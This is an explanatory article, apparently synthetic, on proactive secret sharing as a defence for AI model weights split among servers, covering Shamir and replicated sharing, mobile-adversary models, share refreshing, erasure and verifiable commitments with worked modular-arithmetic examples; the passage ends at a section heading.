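# Proactive secret sharing: refreshing the shares of a secret-shared AI model against attackers who compromise its servers one by one

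## How a model's weights can be split among servers, and why time weakens the split

Proactive secret sharing is a cryptographic method for protecting a secret that several servers hold jointly over a long time. Each server stores one piece of the secret, called a share, and one share alone reveals nothing about the secret. At intervals the servers replace all the shares with new ones without changing the secret, so a thief cannot combine shares copied in different periods to recover it. Cryptographers first developed the method for short secrets such as signing keys. Here the secret is the weights of an AI model, which are far larger. They are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

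Suppose a company serves a model for three years from three servers, each at a different cloud provider. It has split the weights into three shares, one per server, so that any two are enough to rebuild them. In March an intruder breaks into one server and copies its share. The company notices and cleans the machine. The following January the same intruder breaks into another server and copies its share too. The intruder never controlled two servers at once, but now has two shares and can rebuild the model.

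Ordinary encryption does little to protect weights from an intruder with full control of a server. The server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and the intruder can copy them then unless special hardware shields the server's memory. Splitting the weights avoids this because servers can run a model on shares without ever reassembling the weights.

### Additive, Shamir and replicated sharing

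All the schemes below use whole numbers modulo a fixed number q, so results wrap around at q as hours do on a clock. This wrapping lets a random number completely hide a secret one.

Additive sharing is the simplest. To split a secret s among n servers, the owner picks n − 1 random numbers r₁, …, rₙ₋₁ and computes the last one as

rₙ = s − r₁ − … − rₙ₋₁ (mod q).

Each server gets one of the numbers, and their sum is s. Modulo 17, the secret 5 might be split into 3, 12 and 7, since their sum, 22, equals 5. A thief with the 3 and the 12 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret goes with exactly one value of the missing number. The threshold t, the largest number of shares that reveals nothing, is therefore n − 1, and each share is as large as the secret. But losing a single share destroys the secret permanently, as Smith (2024) points out in *Long-Term Secure Archival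 Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*.

Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979 lets the owner choose the threshold. The owner hides the secret in a polynomial of degree t whose other coefficients are random,

f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₜxᵗ (mod q),

where q is a prime larger than n, and gives server i the value f(i). Any t + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree t, so any t + 1 servers can work out f(0), which is s. Any t of them learn nothing. Each share is again as large as the secret, and up to n − t − 1 servers can fail without loss.

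With three servers and t = 1, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 modulo 17 and the random slope is 3, the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, and servers 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 8, 11 and 14. To recover the secret, the participating servers multiply each share by a public weight and add the results. The weight for server i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participating servers j. Servers 1 and 2 use the weights 2 and −1, which give 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Servers 2 and 3 use 3 and −2, which give 33 − 28 = 5. Servers 1 and 3 use 3/2 and −1/2, which give (3 × 8 − 14)/2 = 5.

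In March the thief has only the 8 from server 1. If the secret were 0, the line would be 8x. If it were 1, the line would be 1 + 7x, and if it were 12, the line would be 12 + 13x, since 25 is 8 modulo 17. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and the owner drew the slope at random, so the thief knows no more about the secret than before the break-in. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas an encrypted file stays secret only as long as some problem stays hard to solve. In January the thief steals the 11 from server 2 and can then calculate the secret from the two shares.

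Replicated sharing splits a number into parts as additive sharing does, but gives each part to two servers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to run language models on three servers. A number is written as x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ modulo 2⁶⁴, and server i holds the pair (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), with the indices wrapping around. With the parts 3, 12 and 7 from above, the servers would hold (3, 12), (12, 7) and (7, 3). Any two servers together have all three parts, but a single server always lacks one, so the threshold is 1, as in the Shamir example. Each share is twice as large as the secret, but the extra storage lets the servers multiply shared numbers efficiently.

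No scheme with this kind of secrecy can make its shares smaller than the secret. If t shares reveal nothing and one more reveals everything, that extra share must hold as much information as the whole secret. This hardly matters for a 32-byte key, but the weights of a large model take up terabytes, and every server has to store, and later replace, a share at least that big.

### From weights to shares

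Model weights are positive or negative fractions, usually small, but the schemes above need whole numbers. Fixed-point encoding is the standard way to convert them. The usual formula, given in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), multiplies the real number by 2ᶠ, rounds to the nearest integer, and treats the result as an integer modulo 2ⁿ. For LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, Dong and colleagues set n = 64 and f = 18. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 131,072, and −0.5 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 131,072. The smallest difference between weights that this encoding can represent is 1/262,144. Most of the 64 bits are headroom for multiplication. The product of two such numbers has 36 fractional bits instead of 18, and the servers have to remove 18 of them after each multiplication before the numbers overflow.

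The owner then splits each encoded weight separately. The resulting weight shares look like random noise on every server, so they can't be compressed. A developer who stores weights at 16 bits each therefore needs four times the space for one additive share and eight times for a replicated one. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 GB in its ordinary form and about 112 GB on each of three servers with replicated sharing.

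The choice of modulus depends on the scheme. Processors do arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴ natively, which suits additive and replicated sharing. Shamir's scheme in its basic form requires division, as in the recovery from servers 1 and 3 above, but dividing by 2 is impossible modulo 2⁶⁴. Systems that run neural networks on Shamir shares therefore use a prime modulus such as 2⁶¹ − 1.

### Running a model on shares

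Most of the work in a language model is adding and multiplying. The servers can add two shared values without communicating, because if each server adds its share of x to its share of y, the results are shares of x + y. Multiplying two shared values takes communication. In replicated sharing, the product (x₀ + x₁ + x₂)(y₀ + y₁ + y₂) has nine terms, and server i can compute the sum of three of them, xᵢyᵢ + xᵢ₊₁yᵢ + xᵢyᵢ₊₁, from the shares it holds. The three servers' sums add up to xy, but each server then has only one part of the result and needs two. So each server adds a random mask to its part, chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the masked part to its neighbour.

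Other schemes have different overheads. Two servers with additive shares consume a prepared random triple for every multiplication. With Shamir shares, multiplying locally doubles the degree of the polynomial, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, and the servers need a round of messages to reduce the degree again. The greatest overhead comes from the functions between the matrix multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. These involve exponentials, divisions and comparisons, each of which the servers have to build out of many additions and multiplications on shares.

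Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, measured the total time and traffic for Llama2-7B, also a seven-billion-parameter model, on two Nvidia A100 GPUs with a 10 GB/s link between them. With their method, producing one token, roughly a word or part of one, from a 512-token prompt took 194 seconds and 261 GB of traffic. CrypTen, an existing software library for such computations, needed 429 seconds and 702 GB for the same job. Even a 64-token prompt took CrypTen 170 seconds, compared with less than one second for the same model without any protection. On Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, Zhao and Fang's method took 668 seconds and 985 GB.

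These figures make the case of the three cloud servers look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Zhao and Fang's two parties are the user and the model's provider, who knows the weights all along, and a trusted third party supplies random numbers in advance. When neither server may know the weights, results exist mostly for much smaller models. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) reports a baseline of 200 seconds and 156 GB for BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, on two servers with one consumer GPU each. Second, servers run by separate operators are harder to compromise together, but they are also further apart, which limits network speed. Dong and colleagues assumed 400 megabits per second for a wide-area link. At that speed, 261 GB would take at least forty minutes, even with traffic flowing at full rate in both directions.

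A faster system, from Ma and colleagues, ran the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds, but it treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's input. Each run also uses up 160 GB of key material that someone has to generate beforehand. PUMA, which keeps the weights in shares on all three servers, took about 200 seconds to produce one token with LLaMA-7B from an eight-token prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security assurance for hosted models, found that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models of BERT's size and that delays remain orders of magnitude above those of ordinary inference. The systems measured so far are far too slow to serve a frontier model to many users at once. Storing a frontier model in shares is much easier, since storage needs no multiplications.

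### Why the split weakens

A single share, such as the 8 on server 1, reveals as little after three years as on the first day, but a thief can collect more shares over time. The threshold limits how many shares a thief can ever hold without recovering the weights, and a share copied in March is still useful the following January because the servers are still using it.

The thief has a lot of time to attack a model in service. In PUMA, the owner shares the weights once, before service begins, and the servers use the same weight shares for every query. While answering a query, the servers mix fresh random masks into every multiplication, and they can discard the results once the user has an answer. But the weights have to stay in shares for as long as the company serves the model, because a server that put them together, even briefly, would be the single target that the company split them to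 avoid.

The usual security proofs also don't cover the intruder in the example. Dong and colleagues prove their protocols secure against a "static" adversary, who corrupts one of the three servers, chosen at the start. They add that large cloud vendors are unlikely to collude, which seems fair. But the thief who came in March and January didn't need the vendors to collude, because two separate lapses ten months apart were enough. Cryptographers formally defined this kind of attacker, who moves from server to server, in 1991.

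Raising the threshold helps only by slowing the collection of shares. A company with nine servers and t = 4 could survive four thefts but would lose the model at the fifth. Smith, writing about archives meant to last a human lifetime, concludes that unless the shares are renewed, an adversary would eventually steal enough of them without having to break any cipher. A high threshold is also hard to achieve for a model that is running. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, most protocols for neural networks on shared data support at most four parties, and those for three or four tolerate one corrupted server. Their own protocol supports more parties, but they tested it on image-recognition networks, not language models. In today's language-model systems, stealing the shares of two servers is usually enough to recover the model.

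When a thief steals a password or a signing key, the owner replaces it, and the old one stops working. Replacing a model's weights would mean retraining the model, and Zhao and Fang put the training behind such weights at millions of GPU-hours. A company can hardly repeat that after every break-in. Once the thief had two shares, retraining would not help anyway, because the thief could rebuild the old weights and they would still work.

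After the March break-in, the weights are still secret, but their split is less safe. The company could fetch a complete copy of the weights and deal out new shares. Smith considers the same route for archives and finds that it puts too heavy a burden on the owner, who has to watch every provider and redo the sharing; an outside broker could take over the work, but would then be a single point of trust. For a model, this route would also put all the weights back in one place for a while. It would be better if the servers could change the shares among themselves. The shares can change while the secret stays the same, because 5 + 3x is only one of seventeen lines modulo 17 that give 5 at x = 0. If the servers had moved to a new random line between March and January, say 5 + 9x, server 2 would have held 6 instead of 11. The thief would then have an 8 from one line and a 6 from another, and that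 pair fits every secret from 0 to 16 equally well.

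## 1991: an attacker who moves from server to server

An attacker who moves from server to server first appeared in the research literature as a computer virus. In 1988, the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet. Three years later, in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) asked how a network could keep data secret and correct while infections kept moving from machine to machine.

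In their model, n machines work in rounds, and the attacker has a fixed number of pebbles. At the start of each round, the attacker places them on any machines, using everything learned so far. A pebble gives the attacker complete control of a machine, including the ability to read and change all of its memory and to make it stop, send false messages or flood the others with traffic. The attacker also has unlimited computing power, so ciphers offer no protection. The attacker can't read the memory of a machine without a pebble, or the messages between two such machines.

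When the attacker lifts a pebble from a machine, the machine restarts in the next round with clean software. Lifting a pebble represents the discovery of an infection, and Ostrovsky and Yung let the attacker choose when this happens. The attacker can also leave a pebble on one machine forever, which represents an infection that nobody discovers.

In earlier models of joint computation, from 1987 onwards, an attacker could also control some fraction of the machines, but that limit applied over the whole life of the system. Ostrovsky and Yung applied the limit to each round instead, so their attacker could eventually take over every machine. They proved that a network can still keep a database secret and correct if the fraction controlled in each round is small enough. They didn't say how small, and their method was far too slow to use.

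In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues replaced the rounds with longer periods, or epochs, such as a day or a week, and refreshed all the shares between epochs. A mobile adversary is then an attacker who may compromise every server over time but at most t of them in any one epoch. Herzberg and colleagues also require t to be less than half of n, so that at least t + 1 honest servers always remain to preserve the secret. They point out that if a secret has to last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time available for t + 1 break-ins from five years to one week.

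For the company with three cloud servers and t = 1, a lifetime limit would allow only one break-in in three years of service. With a weekly refresh, the company could survive 156, one per week, as long as none overlapped with a refresh. A lifetime limit also becomes less plausible each year, while a weekly limit is as plausible in the third year as in the first.

No protocol can enforce the assumption that an attacker won't control too many servers at once. A single software flaw may let an attacker into all three servers in the same week, and then refreshing the shares doesn't help. Using separate cloud providers makes this less likely, but the servers still run the same refresh program and exchange messages. Ostrovsky and Yung considered whether the extra messages might help a virus spread, and argued that the messages have a fixed form that can't carry one. That holds for real servers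 only if the program that reads the messages has no exploitable bugs.

### A break-in during a refresh

An intruder may be present during a refresh. In the 1991 model, the pebbles can move between the rounds of a single refresh, so the attacker can compromise more machines than there are pebbles. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore use a polynomial whose degree exceeds the number of pebbles times the number of rounds. Herzberg and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which a server that an intruder controls during a refresh counts as compromised in both the epoch before and the epoch after.

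The line from the previous section, 5 + 3x modulo 17, shows why. Servers 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 8, 11 and 14. To refresh them, the servers add a random line that passes through zero, say 6x. Server 2 adds its update value, 12, to its share of 11 and gets 6, because 23 is 6 modulo 17. The new line is 5 + 9x.

Suppose the intruder stole server 1's share, 8, earlier that week and then lost access. During the refresh, the intruder gets into server 2 just after the server has deleted its old share, 11. The new share, 6, and the update value, 12, are still in memory. Subtracting 12 from 6 gives −6, which is 11 modulo 17, and the 8 and the 11 together reveal the secret. The intruder has in effect compromised server 2 in the old epoch as well as the new one. Under the rule, two servers were therefore compromised in the old epoch, which is more than t = 1 allows, so the scheme's security guarantee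 does not cover this attack.

Under this rule, a break-in during a refresh counts toward the limit on compromised servers for two epochs. With t = 1 and a weekly refresh, the scheme then tolerates no other break-in during the week before or the week after. Refreshing a signing key takes only moments, but refreshing model weights can take hours because the servers have to exchange gigabytes or terabytes of update values. An intruder is therefore more likely to be present during part of a weight refresh.

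The 1991 model also treats each server as either fully compromised or clean, but a real machine may leak a few bits through its timing or power use. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (Dziembowski and Faust, 2026) shows that for one two-part encoding of a secret, the most natural refresh fails completely if both parts leak a little each time. It also proves that a refresh with random matrices withstands such leaks if they are small enough, though this method still requires erasure and private links.

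### Removing the intruder

The limit of t servers per epoch makes sense only if servers can recover. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that defenders find infections as fast as new ones appear, and that a restart loads a fresh copy of the software from read-only memory. If the restart leaves a back door, for example in the firmware of a network card, server 1 remains compromised while the company counts it as clean. The intruder then reads server 1's new share at each refresh, and holds two shares from the same epoch once they compromise server 2.

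The restarted server also needs new randomness. Software usually produces random numbers from an internal state, and anyone who copies that state can predict the numbers that follow. An intruder who copied the state of all three servers, each in a different epoch, could calculate every later update line. The intruder could then combine all the stolen shares as if the servers had never refreshed them. Ostrovsky and Yung therefore require a restarted machine either to draw random numbers from a physical source as it needs them or to receive a completely new supply.

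A clean restart also wipes the server's share, so the other servers have to restore it. Otherwise, the secret would be lost once every server had restarted. But a compromised server might pretend to have restarted to collect extra information. In Ostrovsky and Yung's protocol, the other servers therefore give a restarting server exactly what it would hold now if it had always followed the protocol, and no older shares. An intruder who fakes a restart then learns nothing beyond what control of that server already provides.

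Herzberg and colleagues rely on the system's managers to trigger all this. They trust the managers to install the correct programs and the servers' public keys, but never show them any secret. A company could also restart every server on a schedule, without having to detect an intruder first, but the restarts would still have to work.

### New keys for a cleaned server

The servers identify each other by their cryptographic keys. Each one signs its messages with one private key and decrypts the messages it receives with another. An intruder with full control of server 1 can copy both. Herzberg and colleagues warn that the intruder can then impersonate the server until the keys expire or the company changes them.

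Suppose the company cleans server 1 in March but keeps the server's old keys. At the next refresh the thief, who still has the share of 8 and the keys, impersonates server 1 on the network, sending update values to the other servers and decrypting the ones meant for server 1. This gives the thief a valid new share without another break-in at server 1, and the thief can do the same in every later epoch. The thief then needs to break into only one other server to recover the weights.

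If server 1 announces a new public key and signs the announcement with its old private key, a thief who has the old key can sign a rival announcement. Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (1998), in *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-ins*, address this with a joint signing key that the servers hold in shares, which they also refresh. In each epoch, every server generates new keys, and the group certifies them with the joint key. All servers check the certificates against a single public key that never changes, so it can be stored in read-only memory. In the journal version, they call this kind of renewal essential for running any of the known proactive protocols in a realistic system.

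Another solution is special hardware. Herzberg and colleagues first describe their protocol for servers whose private keys an intruder can use but not copy, much as in today's hardware security modules. Once removed from the server, the intruder can no longer use the keys. The company has to trust the hardware, but the hardware only has to protect a few short keys, not terabytes of weights.

### Erasing old shares

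Each server must delete its old share after a refresh. Ostrovsky and Yung say that protection against a mobile attacker is impossible without this deletion, and *Pivot* (2026), a proactive scheme, states the same condition for every such protocol.

Take any scheme that runs on ordinary computers, and suppose its servers never delete anything. In the first epoch, some group of t + 1 servers must hold enough to recover the secret, or the scheme would be useless. An intruder can visit these servers, one per epoch, and copy each server's complete record of the first epoch. The intruder never exceeds the limit of t servers per epoch, yet has the secret after t + 1 epochs. Refreshing the shares doesn't prevent this, because it only adds new data to the servers. Encrypting the old shares wouldn't help either, because the servers would also have kept the decryption keys, and the intruder could copy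 those too.

Only the honest servers have to erase their old shares. Nobody can erase the copies an intruder has already made, but those copies come from at most t servers in any epoch, and t shares reveal nothing about the secret. If an old share survives on a server the intruder hasn't visited yet, the intruder could copy it later and end up with more than t shares from the same epoch.

Servers must also delete the temporary values used in the refresh. After the refresh above, server 3 holds 15, and its update value was 1. If it deletes the old share of 14 but leaves the 1 in a log file, an intruder who arrives months later can subtract 1 from 15 to get 14. Together with the 8 stolen from server 1 in March, that old share is enough to recover the secret.

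Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, got around the impossibility argument, which relies on ordinary data being copyable, by using quantum states, which can't be copied in general. Their scheme uses one-shot signatures, in which the signing key is a quantum state that can sign only one message. It also uses witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that only someone who can solve a stated puzzle, such as producing a particular signature, can decrypt it. With these tools, a server can keep all its old data without letting a later intruder use it. The servers exchange only ordinary messages, so they don't need a quantum network.

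They need quantum computers and would have to preserve delicate quantum states for as long as they wanted to use them. Witness encryption is far too slow for large data, and its security depends on unproven assumptions, which Shamir shares at rest don't need. A company that serves a model today still has to erase its old shares.

A server can't prove that it has deleted a share, since it might have made a copy first. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) describes a scheme in which the holder of a quantum share can produce a certificate that the share is gone. With ordinary servers, the company has to rely on its cloud providers' word and on its own control of the software.

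### Erasure on real hardware

Old weight shares are easiest to erase from the memory of an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs the model. This memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and a program can write the new share directly over the old one. Freeing the memory is not enough, because the old contents often stay there until another program uses the space. Copies may also remain in the server's main memory, in network buffers, or in files that the operating system writes to disk when it runs short of memory or a program crashes.

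Solid-state disks are harder to erase. Flash memory can't overwrite data in place, so the disk writes the new version somewhere else and clears the old one later, when its controller schedules it. The operating system also can't access some of the disk's capacity. So a server can overwrite the file that holds its March share and still leave much of that share on the chips. Many disks have a command that wipes everything, but the server would need a second disk to hold the new share during the wipe.

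A common alternative is to encrypt each epoch's share on disk under a new key and destroy the key after the refresh. The server then has to erase 32 bytes instead of terabytes, provided the key never reaches the flash memory. But secrecy now depends on the cipher, because an intruder might copy the encrypted leftovers and wait for someone to break it. Smith notes that more than twenty years of public attempts have produced no practical attack on the full version of AES, the standard cipher for stored data, but no one can prove that it will stay secure.

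Backups cause the most trouble because they are meant to survive deletion. If server 2's provider keeps nightly copies for a year, the 11 from March is still there the following January, and a thief who has the 8 needs only to find it. The backup is also of little use to the company, because a server restored from it would hold a share of the old line, which doesn't fit the shares the others hold now.

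With Shamir or replicated sharing on three servers, the company doesn't need backups of the shares, because any two servers can rebuild what the third has lost. With additive sharing on two servers, neither server can rebuild the other's share, so each share needs a backup, and every refresh must also replace the backups and erase the old ones.

### Recorded refresh traffic

An attacker could learn something from a refresh without entering a server, by intercepting the update values as they travel over the network. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that every pair of machines has a private channel. On the internet, such a channel requires encryption, so Herzberg and colleagues assume an attacker who can't break it. As a result, an attacker with unlimited computing power could threaten the shares during a refresh, though not while they are stored on the servers.

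Brendel and Demirel's *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing* describes the resulting attack. An eavesdropper records the encrypted traffic and keeps it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. What the eavesdropper then learns depends on the kind of refresh. If the servers only send update values, as in the example, the recording reveals the line 6x but no shares. A thief who has the 8 from March and the 6 from January can then add 6 to the 8 to get 14, server 1's share of the new line. The 14 and the 6 give 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which is 5. Breaking the encryption has undone the refresh, so the limit on break-ins again applies over the model's whole life.

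Resharing is more exposed to eavesdropping, because each server splits its own share into subshares and sends them to the others. An eavesdropper who decrypts enough of this traffic can rebuild t + 1 shares, and from them the weights, without breaking into a server. An eavesdropper who recorded the owner first sending the servers their shares can also recover the weights by decrypting t + 1 of those shares.

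A one-time pad would close this gap. It masks each message with a random key of the same length that the servers use only once, and no amount of computing power can break it. But the servers must first exchange the pads. Brendel and Demirel consider couriers with disks cumbersome and quantum key distribution costly, so their scheme reduces the number of private links between servers. For a model with a trillion 64-bit parameters, one set of update values takes up 8 TB, and every refresh would use up a pad of that size in each direction on each link. The servers would also have to store the pads until they used them, and an intruder could copy them in the meantime.

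Brendel and Demirel had medical records in mind, which may have to stay secret for a century. They expected keys of the usual length to stay secure for some decades, but there was no guarantee that they wouldn't be broken sooner. Most model weights will lose their value long before then, so a company might reasonably have accepted the risk.

The risk now looks larger. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography now used online while testing its unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and name no algorithms, so an operator can't tell from the statement whether its links are at risk. Both companies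 plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported on separate Anthropic research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research does not break either standard in practice, but Anthropic said that it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of both.

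Changing the encryption protects only later refreshes. Smith points out that re-encrypting a stolen archive doesn't protect the copy an attacker already has. A company that splits its weights now would therefore need the stronger encryption from the first delivery of shares. With only three servers, it could also avoid public-key encryption on the links by having staff carry a 32-byte AES key to each pair of servers. The links would then depend on AES alone, but someone would have to deliver new keys by hand after every break-in.

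## 1995: the first practical way to refresh shares

In 1995, Herzberg and colleagues reduced Ostrovsky and Yung's slow method of renewing shares to a single exchange of random numbers among the servers. Protocols published in 2026 still refresh Shamir shares in almost the same way.

### The basic refresh

The servers hold the shares f(1), …, f(n) of a secret s, where f is a random polynomial of degree t with f(0) = s. At each refresh, every server i takes three steps:

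1. It draws t random numbers and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial with no constant term, zᵢ(x) = bᵢ₁x + bᵢ₂x² + … + bᵢₜxᵗ (mod q). This is a zero polynomial, because its value at x = 0 is 0.
2. It sends each other server j the value zᵢ(j) over a private link.
3. It adds all the values it has received, and its own value zᵢ(i), to its share. Then it erases the old share and everything else it used in the refresh.

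Take the line 5 + 3x modulo 17 again, with the shares 8, 11 and 14. Suppose the three servers draw the zero polynomials 4x, 9x and 6x.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Value from server 1 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Value from server 2 (9x) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Value from server 3 (6x) | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| New share | 10 | 15 | 3 |

The three zero polynomials add up to 19x, which is 2x modulo 17, so the new shares lie on the line 5 + 5x. Servers 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, since 2 × 10 − 15 = 5.

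The secret stays the same whichever random polynomials the servers choose. The new shares lie on the polynomial f(x) + z₁(x) + … + zₙ(x), which still has degree at most t. Each zᵢ(x) equals 0 at x = 0, so the value of the sum there is still f(0) = s.

Suppose a thief has t shares from before the refresh and t from after it. Any guess at the secret, together with the t old shares, gives t + 1 points, which fit exactly one old polynomial. The same guess and the t new shares fit exactly one new polynomial. Both polynomials equal the guess at x = 0, so their difference is a zero polynomial that the servers could have drawn. Every guess therefore matches exactly one combination of an old polynomial and a total zero polynomial. All these combinations are equally likely, so the 2t shares reveal nothing about the secret.

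In the example, suppose a thief has server 1's old share, 8, and server 2's new share, 15. Treating them as points on one line gives 2 × 8 − 15 = 1, which is not the secret. If c is the slope of the total zero polynomial, server 1's new share is 8 + c, so the secret is 2(8 + c) − 15 = 1 + 2c. The thief doesn't know c, and each of its seventeen possible values gives a different secret.

The proof relies on the total being random, and one honest server is enough to ensure this. *Pivot* proves that adding a uniformly random zero polynomial to any others gives a uniformly random total, even if the attacker chose the others. At most t servers are compromised during a refresh, so at least one honest server always contributes.

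An intruder who is inside t servers during the refresh learns more. The intruder sees t points of each zero polynomial and knows that its value at x = 0 is 0, which is enough to work out every polynomial. In the example, server 2 receives 8 and 12. An intruder there can halve them to get the slopes 4 and 6, add server 2's own slope, 9, and find the total, 2x. This does no harm if the intruder has no other shares. But an intruder who stole server 1's old share, 8, the week before can add 2 to get its new share, 10, and combine that with server 2's new share, 15, to recover the secret.

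The double-counting rule from the previous section excludes this case. In *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov and Nikova (2005) found that if a server compromised during a refresh counts in only one epoch, the 1995 protocol and most of its successors fail, even against an attacker who only reads memory. An operator who wants to tolerate t break-ins per epoch therefore has to count such a server in both epochs.

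### Catching a server that cheats

The basic refresh works only if every server follows it. Suppose an intruder controls server 3 and uses 1 + 6x instead of 6x. Each new share is then 1 higher than it should be, making the shares 11, 16 and 4. They are still consistent with each other, but the secret is now 6. If the secrets are model weights, an intruder could add any number to any weight this way without knowing the weight.

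The intruder could also send inconsistent values. If server 3 sends server 2 13 instead of 12, the new shares are 10, 16 and 3. Servers 1 and 2 then recover 4, servers 2 and 3 recover 8, and servers 1 and 3 recover 5. By the time anyone notices, the honest servers have erased their old shares.

Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, in which receivers can check that their shares are consistent. They use a scheme that Paul Feldman published in 1987. The servers agree on a large prime p, chosen so that q divides p − 1, and on a number g whose powers modulo p repeat after exactly q steps. Server i then publishes a commitment to each coefficient of its zero polynomial:

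Cᵢₘ = g^(bᵢₘ) (mod p), for m = 1, …, t.

Calculating b from g^b is the discrete logarithm problem. No one knows how to solve it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large enough, so the commitments hide the coefficients. But they also fix them, because each commitment fits only one coefficient. Server j checks the value it received from server i with the equation

g^(zᵢ(j)) = (Cᵢ₁)^j × (Cᵢ₂)^(j²) × … × (Cᵢₜ)^(jᵗ) (mod p).

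Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to the committed polynomial's value at j. The equation has no constant term, so only the values of a polynomial whose constant term is zero can satisfy it for every receiver.

For q = 17, the servers could use p = 103 and g = 8. Server 1 commits to the slope 4 by publishing 8⁴, which is 79 modulo 103. Server 2 has received the value 8, so it calculates 8⁸ = 61 and compares this with 79², which is also 61. If it had received a 9, it would have calculated 8⁹ = 76 and known that something was wrong. With numbers this small, anyone could find the slope by trying all seventeen exponents, so real systems use a q of about 256 bits.

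Each server sends all the others one signed message containing its commitments and the values for the other servers, with each value encrypted for its receiver. If every check succeeds, every server broadcasts a signed acceptance and updates its share.

### Settling accusations

Some faults are visible to everyone, such as a missing message, a wrong epoch number or two different messages signed by the same server. The honest servers mark the server responsible as bad. A wrong value is harder to handle, because only its receiver can decrypt it. If server 2 complains about the value from server 1, the others can't tell at first which of the two is lying.

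Server 1 then has to defend itself by publishing the value it sent and the random numbers it used to encrypt it. The other servers encrypt the value again with those numbers and check that the result matches the encrypted value in the original broadcast. They also run the check above on the value. If both tests succeed, they mark server 2 as bad for making a false accusation. Otherwise, they mark server 1 as bad.

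Publishing the disputed value gives the intruder nothing new. One of the two servers is compromised, and both already knew the value.

All this happens on the broadcast channel, so the honest servers end up with the same list of bad servers. They leave out the zero polynomials from those servers and add up the rest. If two servers added different sets of polynomials, their shares could not be used together to recover the secret. The servers also alert the system's managers, who restart the bad servers to remove the intruder. Herzberg and colleagues state that the secret survives and stays hidden even if up to t servers misbehave in this way, as long as t is less than half of n.

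### Restoring a lost share

Refreshing creates a new way to lose a secret. IBM's patent application for the scheme, *Method and system for a public key cryptosystem* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1996), points out that servers that never refresh their shares have nothing to do while storing them. A server that goes offline for a day still has a good share when it returns. But if server 3 misses the refresh above, its share is still 14 when it should be 3. An attacker could destroy the secret by keeping different servers offline during successive refreshes. Every refresh protocol therefore needs a way to restore shares.

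The servers must first find out which shares are wrong, because an intruder may have changed one without being detected. Each server keeps a table of g^(share) for every server's current share and updates it at each refresh from the published commitments. Before the next refresh, all servers broadcast their tables and treat the majority version as correct. A server whose own entry differs from the majority version needs a new share.

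Suppose server 2 has lost its share, 15. If servers 1 and 3 sent it their shares, 10 and 3, it could work out the line 5 + 5x and recover its own share, but it would also learn the secret. Herzberg and colleagues prevent server 2 from learning the secret by masking the shares with polynomials that are zero at the point of the lost share.

Server 1 picks a random line that is 0 at x = 2, say 3(x − 2), and server 3 picks another, say 4(x − 2). They exchange values so that each can add the total, 7(x − 2), to its share. Server 1 gets 10 − 7 = 3, and server 3 gets 3 + 7 = 10. Both send these masked shares to server 2, which finds the line through them and computes its value at x = 2, which is (3 + 10)/2, or 15 modulo 17.

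Server 2 has its share back. It sees the line 8 + 12x, which gives 8 at x = 0 and reveals nothing about the secret. The random slope also hides the other two shares. The full version adds checks like the ones above to stop a compromised server from spoiling the recovery.

The patent application gives two reasons to hide a lost share during recovery, even if a thief may already have it. First, the share may have been lost in a power cut rather than stolen, and the servers can't easily tell which happened. Second, there may be more than one attacker, and a public recovery would reveal the share to those who don't yet have it.

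The table is a particular problem for model weights. Anyone who has t + 1 of its entries can combine them into g^s. Herzberg and colleagues warn that this reveals partial information about the secret, such as its last bit. That may be acceptable for a random 256-bit key, but a weight stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so a thief could compute g^s for each value and see which one matches. If Feldman's commitments were used directly on single weights, the thief could recover the whole model this way.

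They suggest Torben Pedersen's commitments as an alternative. A Pedersen commitment has the form g^b × h^r, where r is a second random number and h is another base whose logarithm to base g nobody knows. Every possible b fits the commitment with some r, so the commitment reveals nothing about b, however much computing power the thief has. But the servers have to send and store a second number with every value.

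In each update of the complete protocol, the servers first get new keys, then recover lost shares, and finally refresh the shares. If a thief has copied a server's old key and uses it to sign a rival announcement of a new key, everyone sees two conflicting announcements with valid signatures. This proves that the server's key was stolen, so the managers restart the server.

### The cost for one secret

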